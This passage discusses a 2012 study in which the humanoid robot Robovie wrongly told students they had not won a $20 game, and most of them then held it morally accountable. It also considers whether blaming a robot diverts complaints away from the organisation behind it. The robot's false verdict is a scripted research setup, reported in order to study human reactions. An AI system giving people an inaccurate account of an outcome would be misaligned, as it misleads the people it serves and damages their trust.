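Some people blame the robot itself. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, the type of robot used at the Japanese train station. At the end, the students played a game for a $20 prize, and Robovie wrongly told them they hadn't found enough objects to win. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they considered it less accountable than a person but more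 so than a vending machine.

The study was small, and the students had just spent time getting to know the robot, which few travellers do. It also doesn't show whether people who blame a robot blame the organisation behind it less. If they do, some travellers with a good claim may argue with the robot and never write to the airport.
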